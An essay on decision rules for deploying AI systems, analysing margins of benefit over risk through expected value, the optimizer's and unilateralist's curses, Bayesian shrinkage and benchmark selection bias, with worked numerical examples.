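# Requiring a margin of benefit over risk before deploying AI systems

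## Expected value and what a margin adds to it

After training an AI system, a developer has to decide whether to deploy it, which can mean releasing it to the public, selling it to businesses or using it in-house. The companies with the strongest models face this choice now. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

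A deployment rule settles in advance how a developer or regulator will decide whether to deploy an AI system. One rule is to deploy whenever the estimated benefits exceed the estimated harms. A stricter rule requires the benefits to exceed the harms by some margin, such as a factor of two or ten. Engineers who design bridges and toxicologists who set safe doses routinely use margins. But a developer who requires a margin of benefit over harm will sometimes turn down a system that, on the best available estimate, would do more good than harm. People who favour a margin have to explain why that is reasonable.

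### Expected value and the bare rule

Expected value is the standard way to put a number on a choice with an uncertain outcome. You list the possible outcomes, give each one a value, multiply each value by its probability and add up the products.

Take a hypothetical AI system, and call it the example system. Deploying it brings benefits worth 100 units. (A unit can be a million dollars or a year of healthy life, so long as the same unit measures the good and the bad.) There is also a 0.8% chance that deployment causes a harm of 10,000 units. So with probability 99.2% the result is +100, and with probability 0.8% it is 100 − 10,000 = −9,900:

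0.992 × 100 + 0.008 × (−9,900) = 99.2 − 79.2 = +20

We can get the same answer more quickly by subtracting the expected harm, 0.008 × 10,000 = 80, from the benefit of 100, which leaves a net value of +20. The ratio of benefits to expected harm is 100/80, or 1.25. No single deployment is worth 20 units, but if developers deployed a thousand independent systems like this one, about eight would cause the harm, and the total would be roughly 100,000 − 80,000 = 20,000 units, or 20 per system.

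The bare rule is to deploy if the estimated benefits exceed the estimated expected harm by any amount. The example system passes, but only narrowly, because its net value falls to zero if the chance of harm is 1% and to −20 if it is 1.2%. The case for deployment depends entirely on telling a 0.8% chance of harm apart from a 1% chance, yet *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes estimates of AI risk as "still highly unreliable".

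The sum compares deploying the system with not deploying it, so it counts only what deployment would change. If the system would help cure a disease, the deaths it would prevent count among the 100 units of benefit. If a criminal would have carried out the same attack with some other tool, the attack doesn't count among the harms. The baseline can be hard to define. Koessler and colleagues point out that it's unclear whether to measure added risk against a world with today's AI systems or a world without them. Including the systems that competitors will probably release in the baseline is even worse, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

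Expected value also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, warns that if an operator records only its own costs, such as refunds and fines, it leaves out harm to users and third parties, and a deployment can look efficient because the people it hurts are cheap to compensate. The figures for the example system include harm to anyone.

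### Three forms of margin

Write B for the estimated benefits and H for the estimated expected harm. A margin can then take any of these forms:

- A difference: deploy only if B − H is greater than some set amount m.
- A ratio: deploy only if B is at least k times H.
- A confidence level: deploy only if the probability that net value is positive is at least, say, 95%.

Without a margin, the difference and the ratio are the same test. Pannell Discussions' *322. NPV versus BCR part 1*, a piece on the economics of choosing projects, notes that with no limit on the budget, funding every project whose benefits minus costs exceed zero is the same as funding every project whose benefits divided by costs exceed one. The two tests differ only when m is above zero or k is above one.

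A difference sometimes has a natural size. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* would let *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026)

[Correction: the unfinished paragraph just above, beginning "A difference sometimes has a natural size", is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues from here.]

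Sometimes the required margin is the cost of the alternative. In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), a business system may generate an answer only if the expected benefit minus the expected harm of an error exceeds the cost of having a qualified person review it.

The 95% confidence level describes how sure the developer must be that the chance of harm is below 1%, the point at which net value reaches zero. It is different from the chance that things go well, which is 99.2% for the example system. If 95% were the required chance of a good outcome, a system with a 4% chance of killing everyone would pass, because it turns out well 96% of the time. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk systems, uses a similar method. A system must reach a set score on each of five dimensions, and in safety-critical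 settings the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the required score.

Three systems show how far the forms can disagree. Set m at 50, k at 2 and the confidence level at 95%.

Testers have good evidence about the example system and are sure that its chance of harm is between 0.7% and 0.9%. A large system has ten times the example system's benefits and ten times its possible harm, but the evidence about it is poor. Its developer gives 90% probability to a 0.5% chance of harm and 10% probability to a 3.5% chance, which averages 0.8%. A small system has benefits of 10 and a possible harm of 10,000. Its developer gives 94% probability to the harm being impossible and 6% to a one-in-600 chance of it, which averages 0.01%.

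| System | Benefits | Expected harm | Net value | Ratio | Probability that net value is positive | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100 | 80 | +20 | 1.25 | 100% | Confidence level only |
| Large | 1,000 | 800 | +200 | 1.25 | 90% | Difference only |
| Small | 10 | 1 | +9 | 10 | 94% | Ratio only |

All three pass the bare rule, so the choice of form matters at least as much as the decision to have a margin.

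Each form has a weakness. A developer can get around a required difference by bundling systems, since ten systems worth +9 each fail one at a time but pass together at +90. A ratio depends on whether prevented harms are counted as benefits or subtracted from expected harm. Suppose that 60 of the example system's 100 units of benefit consist of accidents it prevents. Someone could just as well subtract those 60 from the harm side, leaving benefits of 40 against an expected harm of 20. Net value is still +20, but the ratio rises from 1.25 to 2, and the system now passes. A confidence level ignores how bad things are in the remaining 5%. If a developer is 96% sure that the example system is harmless but otherwise gives the harm a 50% chance, the expected harm is 200 and the net value is −100, yet the system meets the 95% requirement. A confidence level therefore makes sense only as an addition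 to the bare rule.

### Thresholds, evidence and bans

People often confuse margins with risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which deployment is ruled out, whatever the benefits. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

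A threshold on the probability of harm can block systems that clear any sensible margin and allow systems that fail even the rule without a margin. If a regulator caps the chance of a 10,000-unit harm at 0.5%, the example system fails. It would still fail if its benefits were 10,000 units, which would give it a net value of +9,920 and a benefit-to-risk ratio of 125. If the cap is 1%, the system passes, and it would still pass if its benefits were only 10 units and its net value −70.

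Benefits are considered earlier, when someone chooses the threshold. Koessler and colleagues argue that they always should be, and describe how maritime regulators borrowed from aviation a figure for the benefit to society needed to outweigh the risk of one death. A regulator could build a margin of benefit over risk into a threshold the same way. If systems of some class typically bring benefits of 100 units, requiring benefits to be at least twice the expected harm would cap the chance of a 10,000-unit harm at 0.5%. Koessler and colleagues also recommend a "margin of safety", meaning a stricter threshold to allow for error in the estimates, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin too. That margin is a gap between estimated risk and tolerable risk, not between benefits and harms.

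The distinction between a risk threshold and a margin rule is not always clear. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only where it believed "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues read this as a very vague risk threshold. It looks more like a margin rule without a specified number, since Google would weigh the benefits when deciding whether to proceed.

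Some writers want both trade-offs and constraints. *RADE* lets operators trade ordinary failures against benefits, but puts harms to people who did not accept the risk under "budgets that act as side constraints, not as prices".

A margin differs from a high standard of evidence, which concerns how well the numbers are supported rather than how large they are. William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer, with mathematical proof that the risks are impossible at the top and "vibes" at the bottom. In between, it places a safety case (an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen) that scientists broadly accept above extensive testing that tries and fails to bring out dangerous capabilities. A developer could have superb evidence for the figure of 0.8% and still have a ratio of only 1.25, while another could claim a ratio of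 50 based on "vibes". The confidence level connects the two requirements, because better evidence narrows the range of plausible estimates.

A margin rule allows deployment when the benefits are large enough, though it requires larger benefits than an expected-value test would. Strong versions of the precautionary principle are stricter, forbidding an activity that might cause grave harm until someone shows it to be safe, however large its benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a view of this type, on which even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium on AI. The essay objects that policy has to weigh benefits too, and that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people now alive will die anyway of other causes.

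### Saunders's factor of ten

The best-known proposal of a specific margin for AI comes from the same essay by Saunders, who worked on alignment teams at OpenAI for three years. He wrote it with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, roughly a system that can do most things a human can. He says his thinking began when a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system in the company's most dangerous risk category.

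His second principle is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The case for deployment should cover harms to the rest of society, assess benefits and harms with similar rigour, and go to independent reviewers. It should also show that the benefits exceed the harms by a significant margin. He writes that benefits of 1.1 times the harms don't justify the risk, but 10 times might, "if you're confident you aren't making 10x errors".

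That last condition is the reason for requiring a ratio, since a ratio of k protects against underestimating the harm by a factor of up to k. The example system's ratio of 1.25 is enough only if the true expected harm is no more than 100, against the estimate of 80. A ratio of 10 would require the chance of harm to be no more than 0.1%, and deploying would still be justified if the expected harm were ten times the estimate.

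Saunders regards weighing safety against benefits as second best. He would prefer developers to have a pure safety case, which bounds the risk to an acceptable level however beneficial the system is. This amounts to a risk threshold. But he doubts that anyone will understand AI systems well enough to make such a case.

A commenter replied that requiring a factor of ten would probably cripple responsible actors, but might still be a good policy. The commenter imagined an American government project with an 8% chance of ending in AI takeover and a more careless Chinese project with a 50% chance, and assumed these estimates were basically sound. A tenfold margin would stop the American project. If that project would replace the Chinese one, it averts 50 percentage points of risk and imposes 8, a ratio of 6.25. But the bookkeeping problem arises here too. Measured against the baseline of not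 proceeding, the American project cuts the risk by 42 points and adds no net harm, so it would pass any required ratio. The commenter recognized that the result depends on counting the harm of one's own actions in isolation.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to drop the number and instead ask how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, and how much they agreed.

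In his reply, Saunders dropped the factor of ten, at least for percentage points of existential risk. He wrote that perhaps the margin was "sort of a crutch" and he wanted something more like a 95% chance of being net positive, allowing for one's own bias. He was still suspicious of deploying a system when its benefits and risks exactly balance.

Requiring a 95% chance of net benefit can be stricter or looser than requiring a flat factor of ten, depending on how uncertain the estimate of harm is. Suppose a developer's estimate of the expected harm is as likely to be too low as too high, and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If a typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of 2, a 95% chance of net benefit requires a ratio of benefit to harm of about 3. If a typical error is a factor of 10, it requires a ratio of about 44. The choice of 95% rather than 80% depends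 on how much worse it is to deploy a bad system than to refuse a good one.

### Caution in the estimate or in the rule

People can be very worried about AI and still propose no margin. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five AI companies' safety policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI. The series presents its authors' views, not the institute's. They write that a risk management framework should estimate the total risk an approach poses to society and halt any approach "whose estimated risk exceeds expected benefits". Taken as a complete deployment rule, this would require no margin of benefit over risk.

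They don't mean the rule to be lenient. They think that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, the most likely result is disaster. They want the estimate to include the chance that developers fail to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous capability, along with a figure for risks nobody has thought of. All the caution goes into the estimate, which the rule then uses without further adjustment.

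Saunders puts at least some of the caution into the rule. The difference matters because a developer who puts caution into both the rule and the estimate may count the same doubt twice. If the 0.8% for the example system already includes an allowance for unknown dangers, a margin justified by those dangers counts them again.

### The reasons offered for a margin

If +20 really is the correct expected value, a developer who refuses the example system gives up 20 units on average. Anyone who wants a margin has to say what that figure gets wrong or leaves out. The main answers are these:

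- Developers pick the systems with the best-looking estimates, and those estimates tend to be too high.
- When several developers can each deploy a similar system, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.
- The analysis that produced the 0.8% may itself be unsound.
- A small chance of an enormous loss may matter more than its expected value suggests.
- Nobody may know which probabilities apply, and some people think that this in itself calls for caution.
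- A developer who waits can still deploy later, while a developer who deploys may be unable to undo it.

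## The optimizer's curse: why chosen options disappoint

A developer who trains ten versions of a model, estimates the net value of deploying each and releases the version with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. This happens even if the estimates don't lean towards optimism, as long as they contain errors and the developer uses them to choose. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The effect is one reason to doubt the +20 for the example system, and under certain conditions it justifies a margin.

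### How unbiased estimates disappoint

Smith and Winkler distinguish an option's true value from its estimated value. The true value is the expected value that analysts would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, not the eventual outcome. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study. In the example, +20 is the estimate, and the system's true value depends on the real chance of harm. Estimates are unbiased if, for any given option, their errors average zero.

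Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of exactly zero. The estimates are independent and follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who takes the option with the highest estimate will usually take one with a lucky error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. With more options, the luckiest error gets bigger:

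| Number of equally good options | Average disappointment, in standard deviations of the estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figure for thirty from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. Suppose a developer picked the example system because it looked best of four equally good versions, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 20 units. The average disappointment would be about 21 units, enough to cancel the +20.

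The options don't have to be equally good for the chosen one to disappoint on average. The chooser picks the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option.

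The curse weakens as the options' true values grow further apart, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, they gave the average disappointment as 0.22 standard deviations. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), they attributed that figure to an error in their simulation and replaced it with 0.54. The chooser overestimates the chosen option by that much on average despite picking the best one 73% of the time. For true values two standard deviations apart, they corrected the figure from 0.05 to 0.21. The old figures still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

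Errors that all the options share don't contribute to the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 units too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is 5 units too high on average. If the two estimates always err together, the average error is zero. A developer who scores ten versions of a system with the same flawed account of how harm could happen mostly makes shared errors. Choosing the highest score then adds little bias, though all ten scores may be badly wrong.

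Oil companies encountered a version of this effect, the winner's curse, decades earlier. When several companies bid for the same tract, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to win and pay too much. Thaler (1988) quotes a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell as saying that a bidder who beats fifty others should feel "ill." The winner's curse requires rival bidders, whose position is much like that of several developers judging the same release. The optimizer's curse can affect even one person choosing among noisy estimates. Both differ from the systematic optimism of project planners, whose estimates are too high before anyone chooses among them.

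### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and to combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. They call this "disciplined skepticism". The expectation beforehand is the prior, the distribution of net value across systems of this kind. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

corrected value = (t² × estimate + s² × m₀) / (t² + s²)

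Here m₀ is the prior mean, t is the standard deviation of the prior (the spread) and s is the standard deviation of the errors (the noise). The corrected value lies between the estimate and the prior mean. It is halfway between them if the noise equals the spread, and if the noise is twice the spread, the estimate gets a fifth of the weight.

A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two throws of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box labeled 60 got 45. A careful chooser could have avoided this without looking inside. The nine labels average 48.6 and vary barely more than the dice alone would cause, so the differences between them are nearly all noise. Shrinking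 the 60 toward the average gives an estimate of about 49, so the careful chooser takes the box labeled 50.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) defines an option's corrected value as the average true value of options with similar estimates. A chooser who expects the corrected value is therefore right on average, however many options there were. The essay also shows that choosing by corrected values gives better results on average than choosing by raw estimates. Neither guarantee holds if the prior is wrong.

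In the coin example, shrinkage changed the choice because some labels were noisier than others. If every estimate is equally noisy and the options share a prior, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a 2026 post, *The optimizer's curse*, arguing that the problem is that a naive estimate of the decisions' value is too high, not that the optimizer makes bad decisions. A developer determined to release one of ten equally well-tested versions should still choose the one with the highest estimate. But shrinkage can change whether to release any of them, because not deploying has a net value of exactly zero, with no noise to correct.

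### One system against a pass mark

A deployment rule usually judges a single system against a threshold. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, showed that people who accept any option whose estimated value exceeds a threshold will overvalue what they accept, even if they never compare options. This happens because overestimates push some options over the threshold while underestimates keep others below it.

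The effect is strongest for bad systems. A system with a true value of −20, estimated with noise that has a standard deviation of 20, passes the bare rule about 16% of the time. When it passes, its estimate is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average, according to a calculation in Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. That is an error of roughly 30 units, which puts the average estimate at about +10.

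A regulator sees good systems as well as bad ones, though. Suppose the true values of the systems submitted for approval have a mean of 0 and a spread of 20, and the noise in the estimates also has a spread of 20. Half the systems pass the bare rule. Their estimates average about 22.6, but their true values average about 11.3, half of what their developers promised, and a quarter of the approved systems do net harm.

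The approved systems are still worth deploying. Even a system with an estimate of +2 has a corrected value of +1. If the regulator required an estimate of at least +10, it would reject systems with corrected values between 0 and +5, and the total benefit would fall. Disappointment alone therefore doesn't justify approving fewer systems, though it is a reason to expect less from those that are approved.

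### When a margin follows

Shrinkage changes the decision when it moves an estimate from one side of zero to the other. By the formula for the corrected value, the result is positive only if

estimate > −m₀ × s²/t²

The right-hand side is the margin. If the prior mean is zero, the margin is zero, however noisy the estimates are. If the prior mean is negative, the margin is positive and grows with the square of the noise. If the prior mean is positive, the margin is negative, so the regulator should approve some systems that look slightly harmful. Anyone who uses this argument to defend a positive margin for one class of systems also has to accept a negative margin for any class with a positive prior mean.

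Suppose systems like the example system have a prior mean of −10 and a spread of 20. If all the noise comes from the chance of harm, an error of 0.1 percentage points in that chance is an error of 10 units in net value. The example system then fares as follows:

| Noise in the chance of harm | Noise in net value (s) | s²/t² | Required estimate | Corrected value of the example system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
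| 0.1 points | 10 | 0.25 | +2.5 | +14 |
| 0.2 points | 20 | 1 | +10 | +5 |
| 0.4 points | 40 | 4 | +40 | −4 |
| 0.6 points | 60 | 9 | +90 | −7 |

The system passes with noise of 20 units but fails with noise of 40, although the estimate is +20 in both cases. Requiring an estimate of +40 caps the expected harm at 60, so the benefits must be at least 1.67 times the harm. Saunders's factor of ten would cap the expected harm at 10 and require an estimate of +90. This argument supports that requirement only if the noise is three times the spread of the prior.

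Above about 63 units of noise, the required estimate exceeds +100. The example system's benefits are only 100, so it would fail even if its developer estimated the risk at zero. A lower estimate of the same quality can't help it, and only better testing can. (The bell curve is a crude model here, since a chance of harm can't fall below zero, but noise has much the same effect in more realistic models.)

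All this applies to raw estimates. If the analysts reached +20 by combining their test results with a sensible prior, the estimate needs no further correction and the bare rule is right. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked whether the essay's point was just that people shouldn't treat unbiased estimates as Bayesian expected values. That is about right for a deployment rule. The objection that a correct expected value needs no margin is sound, but the optimizer's curse is a reason to doubt that the developer's number is a correct expected value.

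### How much selection inflates AI test scores

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this bias on public AI leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of 173 entries shared the lead in early 2026 with 79.2%. The researchers estimated that selection had inflated this score by 0.9 percentage points. Of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest figure came from a test with only 50 tasks. The researchers advise developers to claim a record only if their lead exceeds the inflation, which is a margin rule for claims of superiority.

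Developers can add to the bias by testing many versions in private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. To see what a developer can gain from luck alone, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, but a developer who could publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one would have gained four places. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

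Hiding test results also deprives a regulator of useful evidence. If versions of one model are similar in true value, low scores for the rejected versions suggest that the chosen version got a lucky score.

Automatic search makes it even easier to try many options and pick the best. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated that if a program tried 20 changes to a model's instructions and scored them on 50 maths problems, the best would typically look 6.2 points better even if none of the changes did anything.

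These studies measured how well models do their tasks. A developer who tries many safeguards and keeps the one that blocks the most attacks in testing makes the same kind of selection, so that safeguard will probably block a smaller share of attacks in use than in testing. But how much the selection inflates the test result depends on how many safeguards the developer tries, how much they differ and how noisy the tests are, so the leaderboard figures are not reliable estimates of the inflation in safety tests.

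Hu and Tang tested the margin formula by having small language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model generated four rewrites, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions to approximate its true value.

The prior mean changed from positive to negative after the first rewrite. The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction often helped, and on one task at least 75% of first rewrites did. Only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, and their average effect was negative in every setting. A margin therefore makes sense only after the first rewrite.

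Yet over whole runs the margin didn't help. With 16 test questions, a rule whose threshold came from a pilot study ended 2.1 points below the rule of accepting any measured gain, though the difference may be due to chance. One possible reason is that the runs reused the same questions. An instruction that won by luck keeps its inflated score, and each new instruction has to beat that score, which has the effect of a margin. In isolated decisions on fresh questions, thresholds based on a prior did improve the results. A single decision to deploy, based on fresh tests, resembles those isolated decisions. Repeatedly replacing a model based on the same benchmark is more like the whole runs, so an extra margin may be excessive there.

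### Correcting the bias with fresh evidence

The most direct correction is to choose a system with one set of tests and estimate its value with another. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the second estimate is unbiased even for the chosen system, because luck in the first tests does not affect the second. Hu and Tang tried this by scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

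Testers often have too few questions to set some aside permanently. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing the shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splitting a separate pool of questions at random. Each split uses one part to weigh the candidates and the other to score the result, and the scores are averaged over the splits. Xu and colleagues draw random samples of the existing questions, rank the models again on each sample, and record how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full set. In a check against held-out questions, this method cut the average overstatement of the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

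None of these methods is best in every case. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for randomized experiments and found that the raw estimate does best when the options differ greatly, while methods that split the data do best when the options are similar.

Independently testing the winning version removes the bias that comes from choosing among versions. But if a regulator approves that version only when the new estimate is above zero, the satisficer's curse returns, because overestimates are more likely to pass and the estimates for approved systems will be too high on average. The regulator therefore still needs a prior for the approval decision.

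The other limit is that much of any estimate of an AI system's net value comes from a model of what might happen, because nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that hasn't occurred. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examined studies in which researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much a new policy would gain. Such studies can report false gains even when researchers train a separate model on held-out data or show that the model is accurate or well calibrated.

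### Which prior suits frontier AI

Ben-Haim raises the main objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy when he asks of its probability distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?" The objection is strongest for the margin, because the sign of m₀ determines whether there should be one.

The record of past releases may be good enough for estimating common harms, such as wrong answers to customers, but it is nearly useless for rare catastrophes. Suppose developers have released a hundred systems like the example system and none has caused the 10,000-unit harm. If the chance of harm was 0.8% per release, making each release worth +20, the probability of that record was 45%. If the chance was 1.2%, making each release worth −20, the probability was 30%. The clean record therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.5 to 1. A new system may also be able to do things that none of the hundred could.

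Without data, people rely on their general views about AI. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence, would presumably give such a system a hugely negative prior mean. Someone impressed by the benefits of earlier technologies would choose a positive one. In the example with noise of 40, each unit of disagreement about the prior mean changes the margin by 4 units. A developer therefore has an interest in a high prior mean, and a regulator who sets it largely determines the outcome.

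A person who is unsure how good such systems are does not necessarily need to demand a large margin, because uncertainty widens the prior and a wider prior gives the estimate more weight. With a prior mean of −10 and noise of 20, a spread of 10 requires an estimate of +40, while a spread of 40 requires only +2.5. A large margin makes sense only if the person is fairly confident that systems of this kind do harm on average, or if the estimates are very noisy.

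The right prior also depends on the kind of system. In Hu and Tang's runs, the same process produced mostly helpful changes at the start and mostly harmful ones later. A regulator could reasonably use one prior for minor updates to a deployed model and another for the first model with a given dangerous ability. It could publish both and ask its critics for better ones. Critics can at least challenge a published prior, but if the regulator requires a margin of "ten times" without giving a reason, they have to guess what it believes.

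Ben-Haim prefers to decide on the worst acceptable result and choose the option that stays acceptable under the largest error, without using a prior. If the worst acceptable result is a net value of zero, the example system can withstand an error of 20 units, which is one standard deviation if the noise has a standard deviation of 20 and half of one if it is 40. A rule that requires systems to withstand errors of, say, two standard deviations sets a margin that grows with the noise. But someone still has to choose the number of standard deviations, and a person with no view about how good such systems are has little reason to prefer two to one.

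### Estimates that are too good to be true

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are almost impossible. Risk estimates can contain very large errors, for instance if an analyst misplaces a decimal point or overlooks the main way a system could cause harm. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the average true value of options with estimates above a threshold can rise or fall as the threshold rises, depending on how heavy-tailed the errors are. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit, the average grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values much less so, the average falls back to the prior mean. The options with the highest estimates are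 then mostly the ones with the largest errors.

A small change to the running example has a similar effect. The prior mean stays at −10 and the spread and noise at 20, but the analysis now has a 5% chance of going badly wrong, in which case the noise is 200. An estimate of +20 still corrects to about +5, and +60 corrects to about +21. But +80 corrects to only about +12, and +100 to about −5, because estimates this high are more likely to come from a failed analysis than from a superb system. They would also clear almost any margin, so to catch these errors a regulator needs to recheck results that look too good instead of relying on a higher margin.

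*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a program generates many answers to a question and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. If the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, generating more answers eventually makes the choice worse. Even if the errors follow a bell curve, the chosen answer can be worse than a random one when the errors are largest for the worst answers. This should worry regulators if the most dangerous AI systems are also the hardest to assess.

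These failures seem uncommon, at least for scoring models. Gui and colleagues found few in public data covering several kinds of task, all of them in code generation. The scoring models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. But researchers can check a scoring model against thousands of answers. Estimates of catastrophic risk have no comparable record of correct and incorrect predictions, so how heavy their tails are is largely guesswork.

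### One margin for every system

Even with the right prior and bell-curve errors, a fixed margin is a poor substitute for shrinkage if some systems are better tested than others. Suppose half the systems submitted for approval are well tested, with noise of 10, and half are poorly tested, with noise of 40. Both groups have a prior mean of −10 and a spread of 20. The table shows the average true value per system considered under each rule, counting a refused system as zero.

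| Rule | Well tested | Poorly tested | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 3.2 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| Margin of 8 for every system | 3.1 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Margin of 20 for every system | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Margin of 1.645 times the noise | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Shrinkage (margins of 2.5 and 40) | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

For the poorly tested systems, the bare rule is worse than refusing them all. But a margin of 20 for every system is slightly worse overall than no margin, because it rejects so many good, well-tested systems. The best single margin, about 8, captures less than a third of what shrinkage gains over the bare rule. The margin of 1.645 times the noise is the usual statistical test at the 95% level. It adjusts to the noise but ignores the prior, and it is too strict for both groups.

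A regulator might still prefer a fixed margin because it is simple and leaves less to argue about. Shrinkage needs a figure for the noise in each estimate, and the developer, who knows most about the tests, benefits from understating it. A compromise is to set two or three margins and tie them to facts the regulator can check, such as whether outsiders have repeated the tests. This also rewards better testing. With a prior mean of −10 and a spread of 20, a developer who halves the noise from 40 to 20 lowers the required estimate from +40 to +10.

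## When several developers can each deploy

Shrinkage corrects the estimate of a developer who decides alone. But several companies can often build similar systems at about the same time, and the public bears the risk as soon as one of them releases its version. The company that most overestimates its system's net benefit is the most likely to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

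### The most optimistic developer decides

One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". They became the country's most reviled pest. It took only one importer to cause this, no matter how many others had decided against it.

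In the model, each of N agents can take a step and wants to take it only if the step's true value V is positive. None of them knows V, but each has an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error. The agents all care about the common good, the value is the same whoever acts, and only one of them needs to act for the step to happen. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of the N agents makes that mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

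The system in the previous section's example has a true value of −20, and the errors in estimates of its value have a standard deviation of 20. One developer applying the bare rule releases it 16% of the time. If five developers can each release it, the chance that at least one does is 58%. If each demands a margin of 20, a developer releases it only when the error is above +40. The chance of release then falls to 2% with one developer and 11% with five.

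A margin also blocks good systems, but it blocks fewer when several developers can each deploy, because a good system is deployed if any one of them approves it. The table compares a system worth −20 with one worth +20.

| Who decides | Chance of releasing the bad system | Chance of releasing the good system |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, no margin | 16% | 84% |
| One developer, margin of 20 | 2% | 50% |
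| Any of five, no margin | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any of five, each with a margin of 20 | 11% | 97% |
| Five by majority vote, no margin | 3% | 97% |
| Five who average their estimates, no margin | 1% | 99% |

Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best margin for a prior with a mean of zero and noise equal to the prior's spread. If the noise and spread are both 20 units, the best margin is about 11 units for two developers and 20 for four, provided they all use it. For a single developer it is zero, as in the previous section. Having several developers is therefore a separate reason for a margin, and it applies even to systems that are as likely to do good as harm.

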